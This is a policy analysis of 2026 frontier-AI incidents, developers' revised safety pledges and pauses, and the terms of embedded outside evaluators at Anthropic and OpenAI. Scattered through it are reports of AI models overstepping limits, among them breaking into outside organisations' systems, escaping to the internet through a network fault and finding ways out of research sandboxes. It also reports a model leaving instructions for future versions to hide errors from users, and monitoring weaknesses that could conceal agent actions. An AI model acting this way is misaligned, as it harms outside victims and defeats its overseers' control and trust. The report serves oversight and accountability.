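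The developer is also responsible for how its model behaves once something has gone wrong. In July Anthropic described its cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. By September it had found two recurring problems. The model explained away evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take potentially harmful actions to finish a task. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Only the developer could have trained the model out of these tendencies, although better network settings would have kept it from reaching strangers' computers.

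In the British case, AISI, a state body, bears the main responsibility for containment because it allowed internet access, wrote the instructions and chose the monitoring. It admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Anthropic and OpenAI had trained the models that reached real systems and had agreed to let AISI switch off their filters.

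### Independence and containment

A tester has *independence of judgement* if it can reach a conclusion that the developer dislikes. It is *competent at containment* if it can keep the model away from other people's systems during the test. Nothing in these cases suggests that independence makes a tester better at containment. AISI, Irregular and OpenAI all failed to contain a test within the same few months, though they differ in independence. AISI is a public body that doesn't need to sell its services to developers, Irregular depends on developers as customers, and OpenAI was testing its own models when they attacked Hugging Face.

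Outside testers may even be at a disadvantage, because the developer knows more about how a new model behaves. If they base their precautions on last year's models, those precautions can easily be too weak, as AISI's were.

Independence may have made more difference to disclosure. AISI published an unflattering account of its mistakes a week after discovering them, while Irregular timed its report around its customers' announcements. Two cases are weak evidence, but a firm that needs its customers' goodwill has an obvious reason to let them publish first.

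### What a contract or licence would have to assign

OpenAI's review of its arrangements with outside testers covers the scope of a test, internet access, isolation, the handling of credentials, monitoring, the conditions for stopping, and whom to notify. These are the right subjects, but an agreement also has to name who does each job. The failures of 2026 suggest roughly this division:

- Before every run, the tester checks from inside the test machine what it can reach, and makes sure that no fictional name belongs to a real organisation.
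- The developer confirms in writing that the model's instructions match that set-up, and tells the tester about any known tendency to go out of bounds.
- The tester makes sure that the task has a legitimate solution and watches the run as it happens.
- Whoever supplies the software that runs the model makes sure that its abort command works.
- Either side can stop a test alone, but restarting it takes both.
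- Whoever discovers an intrusion tells the victim, the other party and any other developer using the same environment, within a fixed number of days.

A contract could settle most of this between the developer and the tester. It would give less protection to the company whose database Claude entered, which had no agreement with either and might be unable to enforce theirs. Requiring testers to hold an official licence before running such tests could create duties towards outsiders too. The licence could require insurance and set a deadline for public disclosure that no customer can extend. The law could also let victims claim their whole loss from either company and leave the two to divide the cost. Victims would otherwise have to establish whose misunderstanding it was before they could claim.

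A state tester would need someone else to supervise it. AISI intends to have METR review its incident, but that is AISI's own choice, and the two were still deciding the scope of the review when AISI announced it.

Strict duties could reduce the amount of outside testing, which is already fragile. After its July disclosure, Anthropic paused external hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks, Reuters reported. Irregular warns that tests without any internet access can be unrealistic, because real attackers use the internet. But AISI says it already applied fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so testers have options between an open connection and none. A licence could be required only for tests in which a model attacks computer systems with its filters off, so evaluators who do less dangerous work would not need one.

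## Developers' safety pledges when keeping them was costly

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on when they would stop training a model or hold back its release. They adopted the first of these rules voluntarily, when their models were too weak to trigger the parts that would be expensive to follow. Models are now strong enough that following the rules could take significant time and money. Anthropic has rewritten its main promises, while OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and shelved a release.

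### Anthropic's promises of 2023

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September. The policy divided models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own protections against theft and misuse. Anthropic rated its models at the time ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone.

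The policy rested on two promises. Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models became too capable for its protections, and it would "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that the rules for each level would exist before any model needed them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

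Anthropic pledged to test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) and at least every three months. It aimed for a sixfold safety margin, so that the tests would trigger before the model became dangerous. If a test triggered and the next level's protections weren't ready, training would stop. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

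Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it wrote that a rival having a dangerous model would not justify Anthropic having one too. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic said it would consult governments and make its case publicly as far as it could.

### The promise Anthropic dropped in 2025

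Anthropic first loosened the policy in October 2024. It moved to testing every six months and dropped the fixed sixfold margin because the science of testing could not support it. It also admitted small lapses, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. More importantly, a footnote now allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if another developer was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent measures, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

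On 31 March 2025 Anthropic withdrew the promise to define the next level in advance. In May it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had still not defined ASL-4 in the way it had once promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had set capability thresholds for ASL-4. It had set the thresholds, but the original promise also covered tests that would warn of a model approaching the level. Anthropic had not specified the ASL-4 protections either. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when Opus 4 came out, left the details of ASL-4 to "a future update".

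Anthropic said it made the change because dangerous abilities do not develop in neat levels. This is plausible, since a model can be much better at AI research than at biology. But Anthropic could have addressed this by writing separate warning tests for each ability, without dropping the deadline. The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic dropped the promise within two months of the release that would have tested it.

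### Version 3.0, clause by clause

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The table compares three versions on the clauses that could cost the company most.

| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Pause training or delay release whenever protections fall behind | Use interim protections; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of equal or stronger ones | Delay highly capable models if Anthropic clearly leads, or until it matches rivals that all have strong safety measures |
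| Next level | Define it before training models at the current one | Review all thresholds at each upgrade of protections | No fixed list of future controls; developers should make a "strong argument" for safety |
| Rivals | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency | May lower protections if a rival is about to cross a threshold unsafely | No promise to meet the strictest standards alone |
| Theft of weights by states | Left for a later level | Protection required for models that dramatically speed up AI progress | Protection recommended for the whole industry |
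| Preparing for a pause | Manage finances to support one | Warn staff and rehearse | No equivalent |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still promises delays under demanding conditions. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, then defined as those able to compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic is in the lead, it will delay only while it believes its lead is significant. If it is not, it promises to match its rivals' safety only when it has strong evidence that all of them can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would therefore be released from the second promise if, in its own judgment, even one rival was careless.

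A less noticed change concerned models that do AI research. Under version 2.2, once a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced to an acceptable level the risk that the model would pursue its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that this was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out. Two weeks later version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one.

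The practical loss is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, and version 3.0 promises a wider Risk Report every three to six months. But Anthropic can now go ahead even when a Risk Report finds a high level of risk, as long as it explains why, whereas the old rule required it to show that the risk was acceptable.

Later versions have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body it consults on changes to the policy, the power to order outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require it. This is a statement of intent, so Anthropic could decide not to pause without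 breaking it. The same version guarantees at least 200 employees access to the unredacted reports, down from all staff with regular clearance.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's central argument is that the public cares about the total risk from all developers, and that a careful developer could increase that risk by stopping alone. If the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

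Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons. Its tests had become ambiguous, because models passed the quick biology tests and stronger models were released before longer studies could finish. Governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Some of the highest protections may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The think tank RAND says stopping the most capable state attackers from stealing weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

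*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, gives another reason. Crossing a threshold triggered burdensome duties, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one. This is a real problem, but it comes from letting the company judge its own thresholds. An outside judge would remove most of the incentive and keep the pause. Anthropic more or less agrees, since it writes that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably to have third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

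In the critics' best answer, Williams and Freund argue that if a leading developer paused, it would show that it took the danger seriously, which could push governments and rivals to act. A developer that called the risk unacceptable in a report but still justified a launch would not get the same reaction. Williams and Freund add that other companies, many of which modelled their rules on Anthropic's, may now weaken their own.

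Williams and Freund still narrowly side with Anthropic. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and the 2024 footnote had already made every commitment conditional. They think it better to admit this than to retain a promise that nobody expects the company to honour. It is hard to disagree, but Anthropic could have been honest without going so far. Williams and Freund themselves suggest promises that it could easily have made without conditions, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability.

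The argument about rivals also has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation. Second, any developer can use the same reasoning. Suppose four developers each add two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave three quarters of the danger in place, and if all four act on that, the risk stays at about eight points. Anthropic is right that this calls for rules covering everyone, but until such rules exist, careless developers can use its argument to excuse themselves too.

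### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar escape clause to its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

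On paper, OpenAI's clause was stricter than Anthropic's footnote, which a rival could trigger just by being on track to cross a threshold. OpenAI's clause requires a release and sets a minimum for the safeguards. But OpenAI decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, much as Anthropic does. The clause may have changed, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

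### The pauses and the shelved release of 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face attack and a finding that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the framework's "Critical" level for hacking, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and it held its largest planned run until 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model with extra safeguards.

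The new monitoring may well cost OpenAI more than the pause did. Constantin estimates that it requires about 20% extra computing, which over a year equals the computing used in roughly ten weeks of the monitored work.

The second pause began on 20 September, when a model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person was reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped both training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found several ways out, which OpenAI says it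 has closed.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access but didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research described a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

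At the end of September 2026, news came out that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests. About seven weeks later, on 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave it as an example of a model held back for more safety work. Anyone can check that the model is not on sale, but only OpenAI knows how it performed in the tests. Withholding a model from the public also does not necessarily stop the company from using it internally.

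After discovering that its models had broken into real organisations, Anthropic also halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. No outsider has confirmed what it stopped or when. The company released a new model in September, so the halt did not keep it out of the market for long.

OpenAI has also changed how it decides whether to continue, proposing *safety cases* in September and introducing them by November. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, whereas under a capability threshold testers often have to show that a model is dangerous. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches customers. An internal advisory group may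 review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

Safety cases are only as strict as the people who judge them. Anthropic admits this about its own "strong arguments", writing that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". A fixed threshold at least lets outsiders see when a company moves it.

### Do developers stop when it matters?

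One reading of this history is that safety promises last only until competition makes them hard to keep. Anthropic's record gives this reading a good deal of support. It dropped its commitment to define ASL-4 just before its first ASL-3 model, and its commitment on AI research two weeks after saying it could barely rule the threshold out. It gave up its general promise to pause before any model had required a pause. It published its reasons each time, and some are good. But a company that wanted to avoid breaking its promises would have acted in much the same way.

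However, Anthropic did keep some burdensome promises. It introduced the ASL-3 protections in 2025, when it was still unsure whether Opus 4 needed them, and has kept them since. It describes their cost as reasonable. The record better fits the narrower claim that Anthropic keeps its promises when the burden is manageable and rewrites the others before it has to meet them. Competition only partly explains this, because one company could not meet a security standard that RAND considers out of reach, even if it wanted to.

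The other reading is that developers do stop once a danger is concrete, whatever they have promised. OpenAI's two pauses, the shelved release and Anthropic's halt all support this reading. Hardly any of this restraint came from the published pledges. Version 3.0 did not require Anthropic to stop anything in these circumstances. OpenAI's August pause came closest to applying a written rule, since the Critical threshold was one of its triggers.

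The danger was already concrete before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's staff had let the June run continue despite an alert, and they restarted the tests within days of the compromise they found in July. The company began to stop properly only after there was a victim and a public scandal. By then it also had better monitoring and leaders who understood the problem, so the scandal may not have caused the change.

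The pauses were also short, so they are limited evidence about competition. Nobody has shown that a frontier developer would stop for six months while its rivals moved ahead. Still, OpenAI released its strongest model to date within days of ending the August pause. This slightly weakens Anthropic's argument that a developer that stops alone would fall behind, since a two-week pause evidently does not have that effect. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise to stop for a few weeks after a serious failure at very little risk.

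### Telling restraint from exposure

A developer may stop because it thinks the risk is too high, or because outsiders already know about the problem and continuing would badly damage its reputation. The September pause is some evidence that OpenAI acted out of concern about the risk. Its own monitoring caught the problem, and by the company's dates the pause began the same day, before the public had heard of it. But OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny and could expect the story to come out. The Associated Press connected the pause with a different embarrassing incident, in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

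Better evidence would come from incidents that never became public. Suppose a developer's records contained 40 serious alerts, half of which outsiders had learned about. If the developer had stopped work after 16 of the 20 public alerts but only 4 of the 20 private ones, exposure would be the likelier reason for stopping. Equal rates would point to real restraint. The comparison would have to include alerts that staff dismissed and match alerts of similar severity, since worse incidents are more likely to come out. The evaluators to whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised employee-like access could make this comparison if the companies let them see the complete list of alerts.

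How a pause ends can be as informative about a developer's commitment to safety as how it starts. A developer that takes the risk seriously can write down what must be true before work resumes and have an outsider confirm it. OpenAI said in September that it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left the decision with OpenAI. If a company's pauses tended to end when rivals launched new models, with the repairs still unfinished, that would be evidence against its commitment. Dated records of who decided to stop, and what they knew about coming press reports, would also help show why the company paused, if an outsider could verify that they were written at the time.

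## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the access of an employee, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. By mid-November both companies had brought in evaluators, but on very different terms. An evaluator with this access could check much of what outsiders have had to take on trust, including what a company knew when it paused a training run. But readers can judge an evaluator's conclusions only if they know what it saw and what it was free to publish.

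### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for this, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), eight months before the pledges. An audit's level indicates how far readers can rely on the auditor's conclusions, and it falls as the auditor depends more on the company's word. Because the levels grade audits rather than companies, a developer with poor safeguards could fail an audit at the highest level.

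AAL-1 was the highest level that outside assessors had reached at the start of 2026. At this level, the auditor mostly examines one system and relies heavily on information from the company. The auditor can run its own tests, but has to trust that the company has provided the right model and left out nothing important. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier models.

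At AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, the auditor sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. The auditor also looks at the company as a whole, which could include how managers make safety decisions and how staff use models that the public never sees. An auditor at this level could compare what a manager says with the training records, but would presumably still depend on the company for those records.

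AAL-3 and AAL-4 remove more of these assumptions. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it about anything important. Neither level is feasible yet, because checking a document is much easier than proving that no other document or training run exists. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the absence of some transcripts was discovered only through the agents' message board.

A good audit can also go out of date within weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change.

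### What independence requires

An auditor with full access to a company could still lack independence from it. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, and would impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and developers in either direction. They also call for new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Under their proposal, the company could correct factual errors in a report but should have no undue influence on its conclusions, and the auditor should be able to choose its own criteria.

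They also want standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. This matters even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors would score the same safeguards at 40, 50, 55, 60 and 75 out of 100. A company that can guess which auditor is the most lenient can get a 75, even though the average is 56. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, so making each evaluator independent solves only part of the problem.

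### Why evaluators need privacy from the developer

A safety test uses a sample of the requests a model might receive to predict how the model will handle the rest. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to 8% of harmful requests. A test of 500 such requests should find about 40 failures. If the developer sees the requests and trains the model to refuse them, the next round might find none, even though the model still fails on 8% of other harmful requests. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because test questions can slip into training data by accident, and staff who want to fix failures will naturally start with the ones they know about.

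An evaluator can detect this by holding back a second set of 500 requests. If the model now passes all the old requests but fails 40 of the new ones, the developer has fixed its responses to the tested requests without fixing the underlying problem. But the developer of a hosted model may be able to see the second set once the evaluator has used it. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has reserve sets so that testers can rotate the questions, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

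Evaluators can also hide their questions from the developer while the model is answering them. Three Google DeepMind researchers, writing alongside MLCommons' announcement, say that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for tests by governments. MINT Research describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark whose secure computation took just over a minute, so the technique need not be slow.

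Embedding evaluators makes this kind of privacy harder to maintain. The METR team at Anthropic uses company hardware, and the researchers in an earlier pilot at OpenAI used devices that never left the building. These arrangements protect the developer from leaks, but they presumably also let the developer see what the evaluators are looking for. That is a small problem when evaluators are reading the records of a finished training run, because the developer can no longer train that run to pass, but a bigger one when they are testing a model that is still in training. Developers could reasonably have embedded evaluators read the records and leave the secret tests to people outside the building.

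### The arrangements compared

The pilot at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026 and was separate from the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its own agents, and the researchers found several weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

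CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic announced three tiers of access on 15 October. A METR team of six has the highest tier, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the lowest. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements. Its assessors are METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test models for safety risks, and Goodfire, which specialises in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The assurance levels in the last column are the author's own judgement.

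| Arrangement | Scope | Staff contact | Internal systems | Right to publish | Redaction right | Funding | Level (author's judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | Monitoring of internal agents | Some technical staff | Code and documents, under escort | Broad summary only | OpenAI can redact; evaluators cannot disclose the cuts | METR takes no AI company money; Redwood unclear | AAL-1 |
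| Anthropic, tier 1 (SecureBio) | Narrow; here, one chapter of a risk report | Unclear | Limited | Needs Anthropic's approval | Covered by the approval | Unclear | AAL-1 at most |
| Anthropic, tier 2 | Wider than tier 1 | Unclear | More information than tier 1 | No approval needed | Anthropic can redact; evaluator can object publicly | Unclear | AAL-1 |
| Anthropic, tier 3 (METR) | Risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No approval needed | Narrow categories; METR can object publicly | METR's own | AAL-2 by design |
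| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about models subverting control | People OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest some | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records | Two public reports | Confidential material, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect | Unclear | Upper AAL-1 |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | "Deep access", undefined | Will publish some findings | Unclear | Unclear | Not an audit |
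| METR at OpenAI | One large training run; a monitoring test to follow | Researchers and engineers, as needed | Saved models, training and monitoring records | Public reporting planned | Unclear | METR's own | Upper AAL-1 |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | People OpenAI approves | Models and documents OpenAI approves | Public reporting planned | Unclear | Unclear | AAL-1 |

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2 because it covers the company's practices as well as its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to treat the METR team like colleagues who work on alignment risks. Customer data, legally protected documents and the models' architecture are off limits. The architecture is the most significant gap, since it can affect whether anyone can read a model's reasoning. Anthropic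 withholds it because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share it, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason.

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and METR go deep, but they don't go wide. Apollo will check four claims:

- training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions
- demanding tests do not bring subversion out
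- models have not tried it while OpenAI's staff were using them
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it

During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found the model leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can examine the rewards and the available reasoning from training, and can question saved copies of partly trained models, but its agreement with OpenAI covers only certain models and periods. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but a failure in any other run would be outside its scope.

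The pilot is harder to grade. Its internal report may have deserved a higher grade than AAL-1, but outsiders have only the summary. The evaluators had agreed not to reveal on their own where OpenAI had cut the summary, so readers cannot tell whether anything important is missing.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models, so it does not really belong on the scale. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is a sign of independence, but a firm that helps repair a model should not also certify it.

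### OpenAI's terms and Altman's pledge

In October METR proposed that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This is a sensible definition of "employee-level access" because few employees of a large company see everything. Anthropic's terms with METR largely meet this standard, apart from the restriction on architecture.

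OpenAI's terms do not meet it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's work will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so its conclusions should be read with some caution, but the restrictions it lists are real.

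Apollo's terms with OpenAI limit what it can publish from staff interviews. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs or if OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. This is a decent compromise, because hearsay can be wrong and a refusal would look bad. But it only helps if Apollo meets the engineer, and OpenAI decides whom Apollo may talk to.

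Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which he notes OpenAI made voluntarily, but thinks they clearly fall short of Altman's commitment. He is also suspicious of how OpenAI presented them. Its announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge and linked the agreements instead to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that OpenAI and five other technology companies had signed in September. The accord calls for independent assessments of safety controls, which is an easier promise to keep. Mowshowitz sees signs of a retreat and hopes he is wrong.

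The best defence of OpenAI is that nobody has yet settled what embedded evaluators should see. Anthropic said this of the whole field when it announced its first such partnership in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), writing that there are, "as yet, no standards" for what evaluators should have access to or how they should report. OpenAI calls its agreements a first phase that could lead to stronger shared standards, and plans further embedded work. It also has reason to worry about trade secrets, since METR now has people working with both companies. Anthropic deals with a similar worry by keeping its METR team's work from METR staff who collaborate with it on other projects.

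The lack of a standard explains why OpenAI's four agreements differ from one another, but it explains much less of the gap between those agreements and Altman's pledge, because the pledge itself set a standard, though a vague one. Anthropic faced the same uncertainty and had given METR more access a month earlier. Altman has only partly kept his promise so far, and he will have kept it late if OpenAI's next phase offers similar access.

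### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Embedded evaluators learn a lot from employees, who can tell them which records to ask for. On 1 October, less than three weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI said it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information. The case partly involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The three were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had all written publicly about the dangers of AI.

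The researchers replied in an open letter to members of OpenAI's board and several of its safety bodies. They warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. They asked OpenAI to protect such discussion and preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models.

OpenAI answered on 9 October, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said its investigation had found a breach of clear policies that went beyond what the letter described. The company said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that it had never fired anyone for doing so, and that it would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. It agreed with the researchers about monitoring. It declined to discuss the breach further, saying it generally keeps employment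 matters private.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. Some of the public record supports OpenAI. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, which suggests that it tolerated open criticism. But OpenAI says there was a serious breach and will not describe it, so it is asking people to take its word.

The two accounts are also compatible. OpenAI may have had good grounds to fire the researchers, and their former colleagues may still have become more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Employees who don't know what they may say will probably say less than they're allowed to. Without discussing the case, OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing what staff may tell an assessor without asking permission and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those rules. The private staff interviews METR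 proposed in October would also help, provided the company doesn't choose all the interviewees.

### Who pays

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it planned to use its own funds for its work at Anthropic. Its staff accepted free use of OpenAI's models during the August inquiry, but that is hard to avoid when only the developer can provide them. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Refusing company money does not address that concern. A waiting period for people who change jobs would partly address it, but in a field this small it would also rule out many of the people who know enough to do the work.

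Accenture's position is more awkward. On 18 September Anthropic said that Faculty, the consulting firm's specialist AI business, would evaluate its models and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic is funding Accenture's work directly. Anthropic presents Accenture's work helping businesses and governments deploy AI as useful experience. It is useful, but Accenture also earns more when its clients trust AI models.

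On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter setting minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Under the conditions quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have "other significant commercial business" with it, and no payment should depend on what it finds.

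METR appears to meet all three conditions. Accenture meets the first, but the second is doubtful if it also earns significant sums from installing Anthropic's models for clients. Whether it meets the third depends on its contract. A fixed fee would meet that condition, although an evaluator that hopes for a renewal still has a reason to be lenient. In Accenture's favour, it is large enough to survive losing one client, and it plans to do similar work for other developers, as ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports.

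Anthropic's requirements for evaluators, published a month after the Accenture deal, rule out financial dependence on the company. The company accepts that funding should eventually come from governments or a pooled source. For example, developers could pay into a common fund that chose an evaluator for each of them, so that no evaluator would depend for work on the company it was examining. This would also prevent developers from shopping around for evaluators, which Brundage and colleagues want to stop.

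### How much six people can check

In October Anthropic described its partnerships other than METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. So for now, the evaluator that Anthropic is paying has less access than METR, which covers its own costs. But the paid evaluator may end up with many more people. If each staff member costs $500,000 a year, a budget of $200 million a year would pay for 400 of them.

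Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the bank examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Krell thinks the comparison works against the company, because banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of practice. He expects METR to spend most of its time keeping up with the internal documents, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

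Whether six people are enough depends on how common the problem is. If a fraction *q* of a company's records shows some kind of misbehaviour, an evaluator who reads *n* of them at random misses it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To bring that down to 5%, *n* has to be about 3/*q*. If the misbehaviour appears in 1% of records, 300 are enough, and six people who each read 50 a day would finish in one day. If it appears in one record in 10,000, they need to read 30,000, which would take about 100 working days, longer than the four months that Apollo's team of six will spend at OpenAI. This assumes that the company provides a random sample and that the evaluators recognise the misbehaviour.

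Small teams can therefore find common failures, but they could easily miss the rare ones, which may be the most serious. They can improve their chances by starting with records that triggered an alert, or by having AI agents do the first reading. But there are no alerts for failures the monitoring missed, and AI agents make mistakes when reading records, as they did in the August inquiry.

Relying on a few organisations carries another risk. METR, which took part in the pilot, now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if it overlooks a type of problem, it will miss it at both companies. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators in September but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of bodies. Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once, which would help if at least two of them checked the same claims, but OpenAI has given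 its four assessors mostly separate subjects.

### Legitimacy without power

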